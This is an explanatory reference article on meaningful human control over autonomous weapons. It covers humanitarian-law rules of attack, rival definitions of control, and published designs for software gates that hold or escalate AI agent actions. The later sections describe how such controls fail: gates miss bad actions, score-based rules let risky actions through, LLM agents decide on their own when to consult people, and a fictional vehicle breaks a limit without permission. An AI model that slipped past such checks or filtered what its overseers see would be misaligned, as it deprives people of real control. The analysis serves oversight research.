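# Human escalation and meaningful human control in autonomous weapons

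## How a weapon decision is divided between people and machines

An autonomous weapon system identifies, selects and engages targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Armed forces have owned such weapons for decades, mostly guns and missiles that shoot down incoming fire. Many now also use decision-support systems, software that proposes or ranks targets while a person formally decides on the attack. Since 2014 governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty that restricts particular arms. Much of that discussion concerns which decisions a person has to take, when, and with what knowledge. In this setting, escalation means passing a decision from software to a person, or from a person to a higher authority, not the widening of a war.

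### The steps of an attack

Armed forces divide an attack in different ways, but six steps cover most of them: find, identify, select, approve, engage and assess. Suppose a drone crew is looking for a rocket launcher near a village. The crew finds something under the trees, identifies it as a launcher rather than a farm lorry, and selects it from everything in view as the target. An authorized officer approves a strike with a particular munition at a particular time. The crew then engages the launcher by releasing the munition and guiding it in, and afterwards assesses what it hit and whether to strike again.

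Machines can do nearly all of this. Radar and cameras find objects, software labels and ranks them, guidance systems steer the munition, and other software compares pictures from before and after the strike. How well they do it depends heavily on the target and its surroundings. For example, a missile over open sea is far easier to recognize than a man with a rifle in a crowded street.

Approval differs from the other steps. A machine can check whether a condition holds, for instance that an object is closing on a ship above a certain speed, but a person wrote the condition and switched the weapon on. With an autonomous weapon, a person gives approval earlier, and that approval covers more. The officer in the village case approved an attack on one launcher, while a captain who activates an automatic gun approves firing on whatever meets the conditions for as long as the gun is on. According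 to *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by a Stockholm peace research institute and the Red Cross, the core of the problem is that the user does not know the specific target, or when and where the weapon will apply force.

### In, on and out of the loop

Three labels are commonly used to describe the human role. With a human *in the loop*, a person must approve each engagement. For example, the gunner of an American TOW anti-tank missile picks out a vehicle, fires, and keeps the sight on it until impact while the launcher sends steering corrections to the missile. With a human *on the loop*, the weapon can engage by itself while a person watches and can veto. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that defends ships against missiles, works this way in its automatic mode. With a human *out of the loop*, nobody takes part after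 activation. A crew launches the original Israeli Harpy, a small explosive aircraft, towards an area, where it circles, searches for radar signals and dives on a transmitter without anyone approving or vetoing that target.

These labels can overlap. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry, classifies Phalanx, the Israeli rocket-defence system Iron Dome and automatic sentry guns as "out of the loop" because a human's ability to monitor and react is so limited compared with the machine's. The same entry treats the difference between "on" and "out of" the loop as one of degree. A commander who can switch off a sentry gun, for example, has a kind of veto. When using such a veto would take longer than a missile takes to arrive, the system fits either label.

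"In the loop" has a different weakness, because it means only that a person gave approval, regardless of how long they had, what they saw apart from the machine's own output, whether they could refuse in practice, or how many approvals they had already given that day. An analyst who approves a long list of targets at a few seconds each is in the loop. A naval officer who spends a day establishing that a stretch of sea holds no civilian shipping, and then activates a weapon there for an hour, may well have exercised more judgement than the analyst, despite being out of the loop.

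### Autonomous weapons, decision support and the software beside them

An autonomous weapon is a system whose choice of target leads to the use of force without a person acting on that choice. A decision-support system can also choose a target, but a person has to accept that choice and order the attack. It is still decision support if the person has poor reasons for giving the order.

American policy defines autonomous weapons broadly. The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous functions, including those on armed platforms that people operate remotely or from on board. The Pentagon counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition includes "operator-supervised" weapons, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance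 for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), so a weapon with a person on the loop still counts as autonomous. Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the new directive replaced the 2012 version's "human operator" with "operator", though it defines an operator as a person. The United Nations expert group's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) uses similar terms.

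Decision support can enter at almost any stage of a strike. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) places it in target development, target validation, the engagement itself and the assessment afterward. Weapons-adjacent automation, as one can call it, is a broader, looser category of software that informs, filters or authorizes the use of force but does not itself fire. Examples include programs that sort drone video and programs that check a proposed strike against a list of protected buildings.

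A system's place in this scheme can change without anyone building a new machine. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, began as a tool for analysing video, and Assaad and Dorsey describe how its operators experimented with it and began using it for targeting. An engineer who connected a targeting tool's output directly to a weapon would turn decision support into an autonomous weapon without changing the recognition software. This is one reason to consider how people use a system as well as what it is called.

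### The rules of attack

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict, including whom one may attack and how, and it applies to every weapon. *Additional Protocol I of 1977* (1977) is the fullest written version of its rules on attack. It is a treaty whose text is published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the body that watches over the Geneva Conventions. Article 49 defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence", so defensive weapons have no general exemption.

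Under the basic rule of *distinction*, the parties to a conflict may direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives. A civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities loses protection while doing so. A building becomes a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". This last condition is difficult for software programmed in advance, because a house that served as a command post in the morning may no longer be a military objective by the afternoon. In case of doubt, the attacker must presume that a person is a civilian, and that a home, school or place of worship is not in military use. The Protocol also prohibits attacks with weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific military objective, or whose effects cannot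 be limited as the law requires.

*Proportionality* protects civilians near a lawful target. An attack is unlawful if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The treaty gives no formula for weighing one against the other. A program may estimate that a strike will kill four civilians, but whether that is excessive depends on the military gain and how one values it against those lives. Boulanin and colleagues argue that this is a value judgement a human must make, though calculation can contribute to it. The test concerns what the attacker could expect beforehand, so a strike that kills nobody by luck may still have been unlawful.

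Article 57 turns these two rules into a list of tasks, called *precautions*. Armed forces must take constant care to spare civilians in their operations. Before an attack, those who plan or decide on it must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimize civilian harm. They must not launch a disproportionate attack. They must warn civilians whom the attack may affect, unless circumstances do not permit. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least.

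Attackers must also call off or pause an attack once they can see that the target is not military, that the law gives it special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Of the attacker's duties, this one matters most when a weapon is already on its way. *Principle of precautions in attack*, a guide by the Swedish aid organization Diakonia, explains that attackers cannot rely only on their earlier estimates and must take account of changes on the ground.

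The drafters worded the duty to stop an attack differently from the others. Verification falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who are plainly people, but the clause on stopping says only that "an attack shall be cancelled or suspended" and does not name who must do it. Boulanin and colleagues read the whole list of duties as binding the persons who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, including the operator at the console. One could also argue from the wording alone that a machine may stop the attack, as long as a person is responsible for the result. The clause applies when a reason to stop "becomes apparent", but the drafters did not specify to whom. If a weapon flies without a communications link and no one is watching, its operator cannot become aware of such a reason.

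How long the duty to cancel an attack lasts therefore depends on when the attack begins. One view is that it begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. Boulanin and colleagues argue that it begins earlier, when the weapon is activated, because anyone in the area who fits the target profile is then in direct danger, even if the sensors haven't detected them. They borrow the idea from the law on mines, where military lawyers surveyed in 1982 generally felt that an attack occurs once a mine directly endangers someone. If this view is right, a weapon that searches for targets for six hours is conducting an attack throughout that time, and the duty to cancel applies until the search ends.

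*Surrender and wounds* fall under Article 41. A person is *hors de combat* (out of the fight) if they are in the enemy's power, clearly express an intention to surrender, or cannot defend themselves because of unconsciousness, wounds or sickness. They stay protected as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. The rule covers anyone whom an attacker recognizes, or in the circumstances should recognize, as *hors de combat*, so failing to look is a weak defense. This rule is also the hardest to satisfy with an early approval, because a soldier who was a lawful target when the attack was approved can become protected by raising both hands.

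*Weapons review*, under Article 36, takes place long before any of this. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. A single review works better for a rifle than for software that learns after delivery. Assaad and Dorsey suggest reviewing such software continuously or repeatedly, and conducting a new review when users put a tool to a new purpose, as they did with Maven.

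The *Martens clause*, named after a Russian delegate to the Hague peace conference of 1899, applies where no treaty covers a case. Under its modern text, in Article 1 of the United Nations Treaty Series' *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, civilians and combatants then remain protected by principles drawn from established custom, humanity and the "dictates of public conscience". How much the clause forbids by itself has long been disputed. Opponents of autonomous weapons often cite it because no treaty deals specifically with those weapons.

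| Rule in Protocol I | Who owes the duty | When | Rule number in the ICRC's study of custom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction (Articles 48, 51, 52) | Parties to the conflict | At all times | 1 and 7 |
| Proportionality (Articles 51, 57) | Those who plan or decide on an attack | Before launch | 14 |
| Verification and choice of weapon (Article 57) | Those who plan or decide on an attack | Before launch | 16 and 17 |
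| Cancelling or suspending (Article 57) | No one by name | As soon as the problem becomes apparent | 19 |
| Sparing those *hors de combat* (Article 41) | No one by name | At the moment of attack | 47 |
| Weapons review (Article 36) | Each state party | During study, development, acquisition or adoption | None |
| Martens clause (Article 1) | No one by name | Whenever treaties leave a gap | None |

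The right-hand column matters because several major military powers never joined the Protocol. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it without ratifying, and Israel, India and Turkey did not sign. Russia, China, Britain and France are parties. Customary law, which develops from what states do in the belief that the law requires it, also binds states outside the Protocol. According to the ICRC's online casebook, the rules on the conduct of hostilities are found both in the Protocol and in customary law, which covers civil wars as well as wars between states. So distinction, proportionality, precautions and the protection of those *hors de combat* apply to every armed force, even if governments disagree over the exact wording. The United States accepts the core principles, but in 2006 it disputed the method of the ICRC's study of customary law.

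It is less certain that customary law requires weapons review. Assaad and Dorsey call it "arguably" custom, and some governments are wary of conceding that much. At the UN expert group's session in September 2026, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, Turkey joined the consensus on a text that included legal reviews, but stated for the record that this did not mean it accepted the wording as settled customary law. The Martens clause does not depend on an argument about custom, because every state has joined the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which contain their own versions of the clause.

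### Three open questions

The people who drafted these rules in the 1970s could assume that somebody would be planning, deciding and watching. Once software performs some of these steps, it is no longer obvious what makes a system refer a decision to a person, who receives it, and what the system does if nobody responds. There is also the question of what makes that person's role meaningful, since labels such as "in the loop" reveal little about it.

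The third question is whether the person is necessary. Software can also block an attack without asking anyone, and if it reliably blocked unlawful ones, that might seem enough to ensure compliance with the law. Experts disagreed on a closely related point at a June 2019 workshop in Stockholm that Boulanin and colleagues drew on. Some expected that better technology could one day overcome the legal difficulties that autonomous weapons pose, and that users would then need less control during an attack. Others held that the rules require judgement from the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, however good the machine becomes.

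## What counts as meaningful human control

"Meaningful human control" is the usual term for a human role in an attack that is more than nominal, which a label such as "in the loop" does not guarantee. Nearly everyone who uses the phrase agrees that pressing a button on request is not enough. They disagree about how much more a person must know or do, and about whether that person must be the one who fires.

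One case shows the differences. Suppose an officer programs a loitering munition like the Harpy with the signal of one type of air-defence radar and the corners of a search area, then launches it. It will search the area for two hours and dive on the first matching signal it picks up. It has no link to its crew, so no one can watch the final attack or call it off.

### A British pledge and the first definition

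The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from a dispute over British policy. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor, told the House of Lords that weapon systems "will always be under human control". But a 2011 doctrine note from his own ministry had described a drone that looks for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. According to the note, letting such a drone fire based on its own sensor data would be "only a small technical step", and entirely legal if the controlling system properly assessed the legal principles.

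In *Killer Robots* (2013), the British campaign group Article 36 contrasted these statements and asked the government to say what human control meant. The group, which shares its name with the treaty rule on weapons review, proposed requiring meaningful human control over individual attacks. Under its proposal, the operator and planners need adequate information about the target area, why a given object has been suggested as a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects. A human operator must start the attack by a positive action, and the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. Article 36 added that setting certain parameters of a mission is not enough control, since nobody expects any weapon to operate without at least that much.

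Read strictly, this rules out the radar munition, because setting parameters and launching is about all the officer did. Later that year, though, the group looked at weapons already in service and was more lenient. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) discusses sensor-fused munitions such as the SMArt 155, which search a pre-set area for something like the heat of a combat vehicle's engine and strike the first match. The heat could also come from a tractor or a school bus. But Article 36 reasoned that if the area is small and fixed and the time window is short, a commander should know what else is there and can apply the law to it.

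A commander's control over a weapon depends heavily on how large an area it searches and for how long. In a background paper for United Nations delegates, Article 36 (2016) argued that in equally complex surroundings, a larger area or a longer search always means less control, because people come and go and the commander's aims may change. A weapon that operates for a long time may therefore need a way for someone to stop it. By this standard, a commander has a fair claim to control a weapon searching an empty stretch of sea, but a weak one if it is searching farmland with villages.

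The 2016 paper also contains a legal argument. The law requires human judgements about each "attack", so stretching the meaning of that word reduces the number of judgements. Article 36 feared that autonomous weapons would encourage this until a single approval covered what used to be many separate decisions, and it concluded that a machine may not go from one attack to the next without a fresh human judgement. A reusable drone carrying four missiles could do that, but the radar munition can't, since it destroys itself with its first target. Article 36's argument poses a problem for Boulanin and colleagues' view that an attack begins at activation, because that view makes it easier to call the whole two hours one attack.

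### Informed decisions and tested weapons

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, started from the weapons that armed forces already use without much controversy. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, they argued that a definition of meaningful human control that ruled out those weapons would miss whatever is new about autonomy, and that governments would not adopt it.

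Horowitz and Scharre were responding to a 2014 definition from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which said that a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, time to deliberate, and a means of rapidly aborting the attack. The radar munition clearly fails that standard. They replied that the catapult and the sling fail it too, because a catapult's crew could not see everything in the target area and nobody can recall a stone once it has been slung.

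Horowitz and Scharre's own definition has three components. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context. The weapon has been designed and tested, and its operators trained, so that they can control its use effectively. To show what this excludes, Horowitz and Scharre describe a person in a room who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb goes on. This person controls very little. A fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft beyond visual range also depends entirely on sensors and computers, and may have only seconds to decide. But the pilot combines the information they provide with other knowledge about the weapon and the situation, and judges whether to fire.

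Control over the radar munition depends on what the officer knew at launch. An officer might know which signals the seeker accepts, have checked that no civilian transmitter in the area resembles them, and understand what the aircraft does when a radar switches off. If the crew is also trained and the weapon tested, Horowitz and Scharre would find control here, because they say explicitly that it can exist over "fire and forget" weapons that no one can recall. An officer who launches because a box on the screen has turned green lacks that control, and a live video link would not provide it.

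Horowitz and Scharre's definition is weakest when a weapon is still operating more than an hour after launch. Many air-defence radars sit on lorries, and one that stood in a field at launch may be parked beside a clinic ninety minutes later. They mention time limits among the design requirements in American policy, but their definition sets none, and "enough information" refers to the moment of decision. Article 36's observation that knowledge of the surroundings becomes outdated seems to deserve more weight than they gave it.

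Horowitz and Scharre left open whether meaningful human control is itself a legal requirement. Some people treat it as a principle for designing and using weapons so that they can comply with existing law. Others treat it as an additional legal requirement, so a weapon could satisfy distinction and proportionality and still be unlawful because nobody controlled it. Software that reliably stopped unlawful attacks might make the human unnecessary on the first view, but could not on the second.

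### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) draws its account from the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for an action if the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with agoraphobia who sees a good reason to go out and help a stranger, but cannot, lacks that responsiveness. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the "mechanism" beyond the brain to include machines and the organizations around them, and proposed two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

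The first condition is *tracking*. A system must be demonstrably and verifiably responsive to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many devices and layers of software separate the person from the effect. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain responsiveness with a pair of conditionals from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A detection method tracks the presence of children near a target if it would report children were they present and would not report them were they absent. A method can give correct answers in some cases and still fail this test. They cite an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background, which worked until somebody showed it a husky in the snow. A weapon has to track the facts in this sense, and it also has to change its behaviour when those facts give the relevant people a reason to act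 differently.

The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that responsibility lies with the military, while the commander accepts responsibility but overrates the weapon. No single person meets both requirements, even though everyone has acted in good faith. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call this a responsibility gap.

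The radar munition does badly on tracking because it responds to a radio signal, much as the classifier responded to snow. If a bus full of children stopped next to the radar, the officer would have a strong reason to hold fire, but the munition would still dive. It would also dive if the radar's crew had surrendered and left the set running. The officer could still satisfy the tracking condition by choosing the place well, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow people to improve tracking by arranging the surroundings. Their example is a separate lane for driverless cars that cannot cope with cyclists. In a desert with no one near the radar except its crew, fewer such cases can arise, though the crew could still surrender. The tracing condition is easier to meet. An officer who understands the seeker and expects to answer for the strike meets it without having to watch the munition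 hit. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject the philosopher Peter Asaro's view that an operator must always make a decision close in time to each attack.

Their definition does not specify whose reasons a system should track, so a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can have meaningful control over it. The weapon does what that commander wants, and a court would know whom to charge. They accept this odd result, and their account is coherent as a theory of responsibility. But using a weapon under meaningful human control can still be a war crime, so requiring such control cannot replace the rules of attack.

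### Control before the launch

The focus on the officer may be misplaced. In a 2018 post for the ICRC, *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control*, Merel Ekelhof observed that the debate focuses narrowly on the relationship between a human and a weapon. Ekelhof's *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) instead examines how armed forces work in practice, where control is spread across a targeting process. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of a pilot who bombs a fixed, pre-planned target but may have had no part in choosing it, because lawyers, staff and commanders did that beforehand. The Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* makes a similar case with an imagined strike that kills six noncombatants. Asking only whether the operator had control overlooks the designers and the planner who authorized the weapon for that environment.

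On this view, most of the control over the radar munition comes before launch. Analysts worked out where the radars were likely to be, a legal adviser checked what else was in the area, and somebody chose this munition over a guided bomb and settled on two hours. The lack of an observer at the end matters less if they did this work well, but if they copied the coordinates from last week's order, an attentive officer at the launcher can only partly make up for it.

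When control is spread across many people, each may rely on the others. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven raise a version of this objection against the scholar Roorda, who argued that following NATO's targeting procedures is enough to keep autonomous weapons under control. They answer that procedures can oblige a commander to understand a weapon without ensuring that the commander does. They cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including whether an enemy could tamper with the software and whether staff could deactivate the weapon at once. The tracing condition requires at least one person to understand both the weapon and their own responsibility for it, however control is distributed.

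Boulanin and colleagues turned the planners' choices into three kinds of adjustable measures. Some limit the weapon's target types, task, search time and area, and the size of its effects, or add devices that deactivate it or make it fail safely. Others control the environment, for example by using the weapon only where there are no civilians or by keeping civilians out while it operates. The rest let a user supervise the weapon and intervene. The authors call for combining all three so that the user can be reasonably certain of an attack's effects and can limit them as the law requires.

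The officer in the example has limited the weapon to one type of radar, one area and two hours. Human supervision ends at launch, so whether the control is meaningful depends almost entirely on the environment. On a coast that troops have cleared of civilians, the officer might reasonably be certain of the effects. Near a town, planners would have to shrink the area, cut the search to a few minutes or fit a communications link. This account is the most useful one for planning an attack because it identifies what to change. However, it gives no way to weigh an hour less of searching against a video link, and two competent planners could disagree about when certainty becomes reasonable.

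### Replacing control with command

In 2026 some writers argued that meaningful human control demands too much of armed forces, and a philosopher argued that some new software makes it impossible. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) makes the first argument. It says that an enemy can jam the link on which constant supervision depends, and that requiring a human to approve every step sacrifices the speed that made autonomy attractive.

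Their alternative builds on mission command, which has roots in the Prussian army. A commander states the purpose of an operation, its limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates work out how to achieve it. The term "meaningful human command" comes from a 2023 paper by Devitt, who proposed that commanders write directives in advance, modeled on the instructions patients leave about their future medical care. Hepworth and colleagues go further and treat the machine as something like a subordinate, with bounded authority to act on the commander's intent.

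Hepworth and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional driverless vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes, puts concealment before speed, and orders the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a deviation would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle's message does not get through, so it takes the detour without permission, and the commander approves partway along. They present this as the kind of initiative one would want from a good human subordinate.

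The radar munition fits their model well up to a point. The officer intends to destroy radars and has fixed the area, time and target, so no one needs to watch the dive. But the evacuation vehicle in the story relaxed a limit when it lost contact. A munition with the same freedom might follow a radar two kilometres outside its area, to a place where nobody has considered who lives there. An unapproved detour delays the vehicle by some minutes, but a munition that makes one may harm civilians. A weapon's limits would have to be much firmer, and command would then closely resemble the control that Horowitz and Scharre described in 2015.

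Part of the disagreement is over definitions. Hepworth and colleagues take the meaningful human control they criticize to mean direct oversight with the ability to intervene, which neither Horowitz and Scharre nor the Delft philosophers require in every case. The two sides also disagree in substance about accountability. Hepworth and colleagues want to secure it at the level of the military unit, through shared controls and doctrine, and they say that a chain of responsibility always exists. The tracing condition also requires that someone in that chain understood the weapon.

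### Agents that choose what the human sees

*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) is about agents based on large language models, which act well before anyone launches a weapon. Such an agent takes a goal in ordinary words, plans steps towards it, uses other programs or sensors, checks the results and continues. Armed forces want agents for data fusion, combining drone video, radar tracks, intercepted messages and written reports into one picture. It is unclear how far they have got. Davidovic finds no public evidence that Lattice, a battle-management product from the American company Anduril, has a language-model agent at its core, but points to a January 2026 Pentagon strategy to use agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

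The argument is that the features that make these agents useful also displace people from decisions. An agent can decide to send another sensor or accept lower confidence. It interprets conflicting reports, splits a commander's goal into smaller ones and reorders them, and uses a memory that changes its later behavior. It also decides when to consult a person. Even if engineers write an explicit rule for that, a language model interprets the rule, so escalation still depends on the agent.

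Davidovic proposes a modest minimum, that human judgement must help explain why an outcome occurred. A final human signature may not meet it. For example, a police officer might tell a prosecutor that a suspect was seen nearby and owns the right kind of gun, but leave out a video that gives the suspect an alibi. The prosecutor files the charge, but the officer's choice of evidence explains why an innocent person was charged. People also exercise judgement when they build and test an agent, but Davidovic argues that the agent's later replanning puts their intentions too far from the result. Real-time human monitoring is no better, because nobody could keep up without help from another agent.

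With an ordinary radar seeker, the munition passes this test because the officer's choice of target type, area and hours explains why it hit that radar. Now suppose that an agent drew up the search area from hundreds of reports and dropped one about a field clinic because it was two days old. The officer reads the agent's summary and launches. The weapon is identical and flies for the same two hours, but the agent's selection best explains a strike beside the clinic. The officer would also fail Article 36's information requirement.

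Intelligence staff have always filtered what commanders see, and a pilot firing beyond visual range sees only what computers provide, so Davidovic's case depends on distinguishing a filter whose criteria a person has set and can examine from one that chooses its criteria as it goes. That difference is real, but it is one of degree. An agent would leave more room for human judgement if it showed an officer what it had discarded and the officer had time to look. But these agents are attractive because they handle more data, faster, than any officer could check. Davidovic thinks a ban is unrealistic and recommends that governments stop relying on human judgement where it has no effect, test such systems more thoroughly, and build in safeguards that no language model interprets.

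### Too vague to regulate anything?

Because there are so many accounts of meaningful human control, critics doubt that the phrase can be used to regulate weapons. Horowitz and Scharre warned early on that it could become "a pleasant-sounding catchphrase", and Ekelhof wrote that nobody knows what it means in practice. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), noted that people had begun to drop the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether they wanted control over attacks, weapons or certain functions of weapons. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the United States criticizes the term as subjective and ambiguous. It prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", while recent UN drafts use "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

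Those alternatives are hardly more precise, as Article 36 pointed out in 2016 about "appropriate" and several other adjectives. A better defence of the term is that the law of war already depends on terms without exact boundaries, most obviously proportionality. Article 36 noted in 2013 that no one can explain where the tipping point of proportionality lies, but commanders and lawyers still apply the rule, and few people think it should be abandoned because it is vague.

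The comparison with proportionality only partly helps the defenders. Proportionality at least specifies what must be compared, expected civilian harm and anticipated military advantage, and people argue about how to weigh them. With meaningful human control, they still argue about whether to assess the officer's knowledge at launch, the power to intervene, the quality of the planning, or the weapon's responsiveness to reasons. Ekelhof argued in a post for the ICRC that the competing formulas have much in common and that most disputes are about marginal cases. Hepworth and colleagues, drawing on Ekelhof and another researcher, Eklund, list four shared elements: trained and informed operators, the means and time to intervene, a well-tested and predictable system, and accountability throughout the system's life. The radar munition may lack only the power to intervene, and that is enough for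 experts to disagree about it.

A treaty that contained only the phrase "meaningful human control" would let the officer's government and its critics both claim to be right. Drafters can narrow the dispute by adding conditions an outsider could check, such as a maximum search time, a permitted area and a list of target types. In *Taming Killer Robots*, a paper from the US Air Force's university, Cook suggests a similar test based on time, geography and "discernment". The time and area limits would then determine whether a two-hour search near a town was lawful, and lawyers could reserve the broader standard for weapons the drafters had not foreseen.

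## Software gates that allow, hold, escalate or block an action

A gate is a check that a proposed action must pass before a machine carries it out. It can allow the action, block it, or hold it until somebody answers. Davidovic called for safeguards that no language model interprets. A gate can meet that requirement because its rules can run in ordinary software outside the model. In 2026 several engineers published designs for such gates, mostly to stop AI agents from misspending money, deleting records or leaking private data.

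These designs are civilian. Any tests used invented office and programming tasks, and none of the papers reports a gate in a weapon. Two papers from the same year go no further than proposing similar mechanisms for armed forces. Applying any of this work to strikes and missiles is therefore an inference, and it holds only partly for missile defence.

### From proposal to record

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a gate that intercepts an agent's proposed action before it reaches any tool that could carry it out. If an agent proposes to release a new version of a payments program, for example, the gate rewrites the proposal in a standard form that lists who is acting, on which system, with what operation and settings, and how far the effects could spread. It leaves out the agent's reasons for the action. The gate then checks the form against written policy and the current state of the system,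 returns a verdict and records it. The tool runs only if it receives a signed permit for exactly that action.

The rewriting is necessary because an agent can make the same request in many ways. Fatmi gives a plain English sentence and two snippets of code with different field names, all requesting the same release. A rule that looked for the wording of one would miss the other two. Fatmi's system made 95% of its decisions in less than ten milliseconds on a single developer's workstation.

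*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) adds a record of the agent's earlier actions. An agent may have permission to read customer records and to send email, but sending an email right after reading the records could leak customer data. A gate for strikes would probably need the same feature, because each of four attacks on one street may look acceptable even if the total civilian harm is not.

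For the rocket launcher near the village, the standard form might include the target type, coordinates, munition, time window and approving officer. A gate could easily check those coordinates against a list of hospitals. But if the recognition software has mistaken a farm lorry for a launcher, the form will list the target as a launcher and the strike will pass every rule about launchers.

Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, measured a civilian version of this problem with a gate that checks changes to computer code. After some adjustment, the gate caught all 87 bad changes in the collection that had exposed its weaknesses. It then missed 35 of 79 bad changes in new test cases, written by a model from another company that hadn't seen the gate. After Zabolotnii excluded faults in the test and cases outside the gate's job, the gate had still missed 16 of 62.

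The same experiment compared two rules for combining checks. The first refused an action if any check failed. The second added up weighted risk signals and refused only if the total was above a threshold, so a good result on one check could offset a bad result on another. With settings from a vendor's published example, the second rule let through 56 of the 63 changes it should have blocked. It matched the first rule only when the threshold was so low that any one signal triggered a refusal. A targeting program that used a combined score could make the same error, for example by approving a strike next to a clinic because the target identification had a very high confidence score.

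### What the verdicts mean

Fatmi's gate returns *permit*, *defer* or *deny*. A deferred action waits for a person's approval, a new policy or another signal. Approval changes the state of the system, and the gate then runs its test again to decide whether to release the action. *Right to History* (2026) also repeats the test after approval, because permissions may have changed while the action was waiting. For a strike, this second test would be valuable if the gate had new information about the target area. Without it, the gate would reuse the information from the first test.

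Zabolotnii's verdicts are *allow*, *require review* and *deny*. *Require review* is narrower than Fatmi's "defer" because only a qualified reviewer can satisfy it. The design specifies the reviewer's role, sets a deadline and limits the queue. An approval covers only the version of the action and evidence that the reviewer saw, and it lapses if either changes before the action goes ahead. If no suitable reviewer is available in time, the action waits in a safe state or stops.

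*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) replaces the short list with six kinds of interruption. *Escalate* suspends the agent until a higher authority answers, and Tallam specifies no time limit for it. *Pause* may have a timeout, after which the agent carries on. *Defer* waits for a condition and reconsiders at a deadline. The other three cut the agent's permissions, change the action or undo it. If an engineer used a pause with a timeout where the commander expected "escalate", the system would carry on even if nobody had answered.

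Tallam's higher authority can also be another agent or an automated workflow. A log might therefore record a case as escalated even though no person ever saw it.

| Design | Verdicts or interruptions | Who or what can end a hold | If no answer comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatmi | Permit, defer, deny | A person, a policy change or another signal | Deny |
| Zabolotnii | Allow, require review, deny | A qualified reviewer | Keep holding safely, or stop |
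| Errico | Allow, deny, modify, ask for approval, defer | An approver, or new context for a deferred action | Deny (recommended for approvals, the required default for deferred actions) |
| Tallam | Pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer, roll back | For an escalation, a person, another agent or a workflow | An escalation stays suspended |

### When a person is asked, and what they can do

A hold gives a person real power only if the gate holds the right actions, the request reaches someone who can refuse it, and that person has enough information and time to decide. The system must also do something acceptable if they don't answer.

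*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that current products differ in when they ask a person about an action. Some ask about every action, and others only when an action would leave a closed test area or matches a rule the user wrote. One Microsoft framework also lets an agent escalate when its own confidence is low. Relying on low confidence alone is risky because an agent that is wrong but confident will not escalate.

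*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) offers a way to choose between blocking an action automatically and leaving the decision to a person. An automatic rule suits cases where software can observe the relevant facts beforehand, the rule is clear-cut, and a mistake would be hard to undo. Ambiguous and high-impact decisions go to a person by default. By this test, software should block any strike on a building on the protected list, while an officer should judge whether civilian harm would be excessive. The test does not establish whether such a block is enough to satisfy the law.

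*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a rule for when military agents must stop for fresh authorization. Each action gets a score from 0 to 1 for how hard it is to reverse, and the agent must stop once its running total reaches a budget set by the commander. This would catch a series of small steps that add up to a serious commitment. It seems poorly suited to the use of force, though. Each drone in Sahoo's fictional surveillance mission has a budget of 5, so by the formula alone it could take five completely irreversible actions before it had to stop. An armed version would need a separate rule for releasing a weapon.

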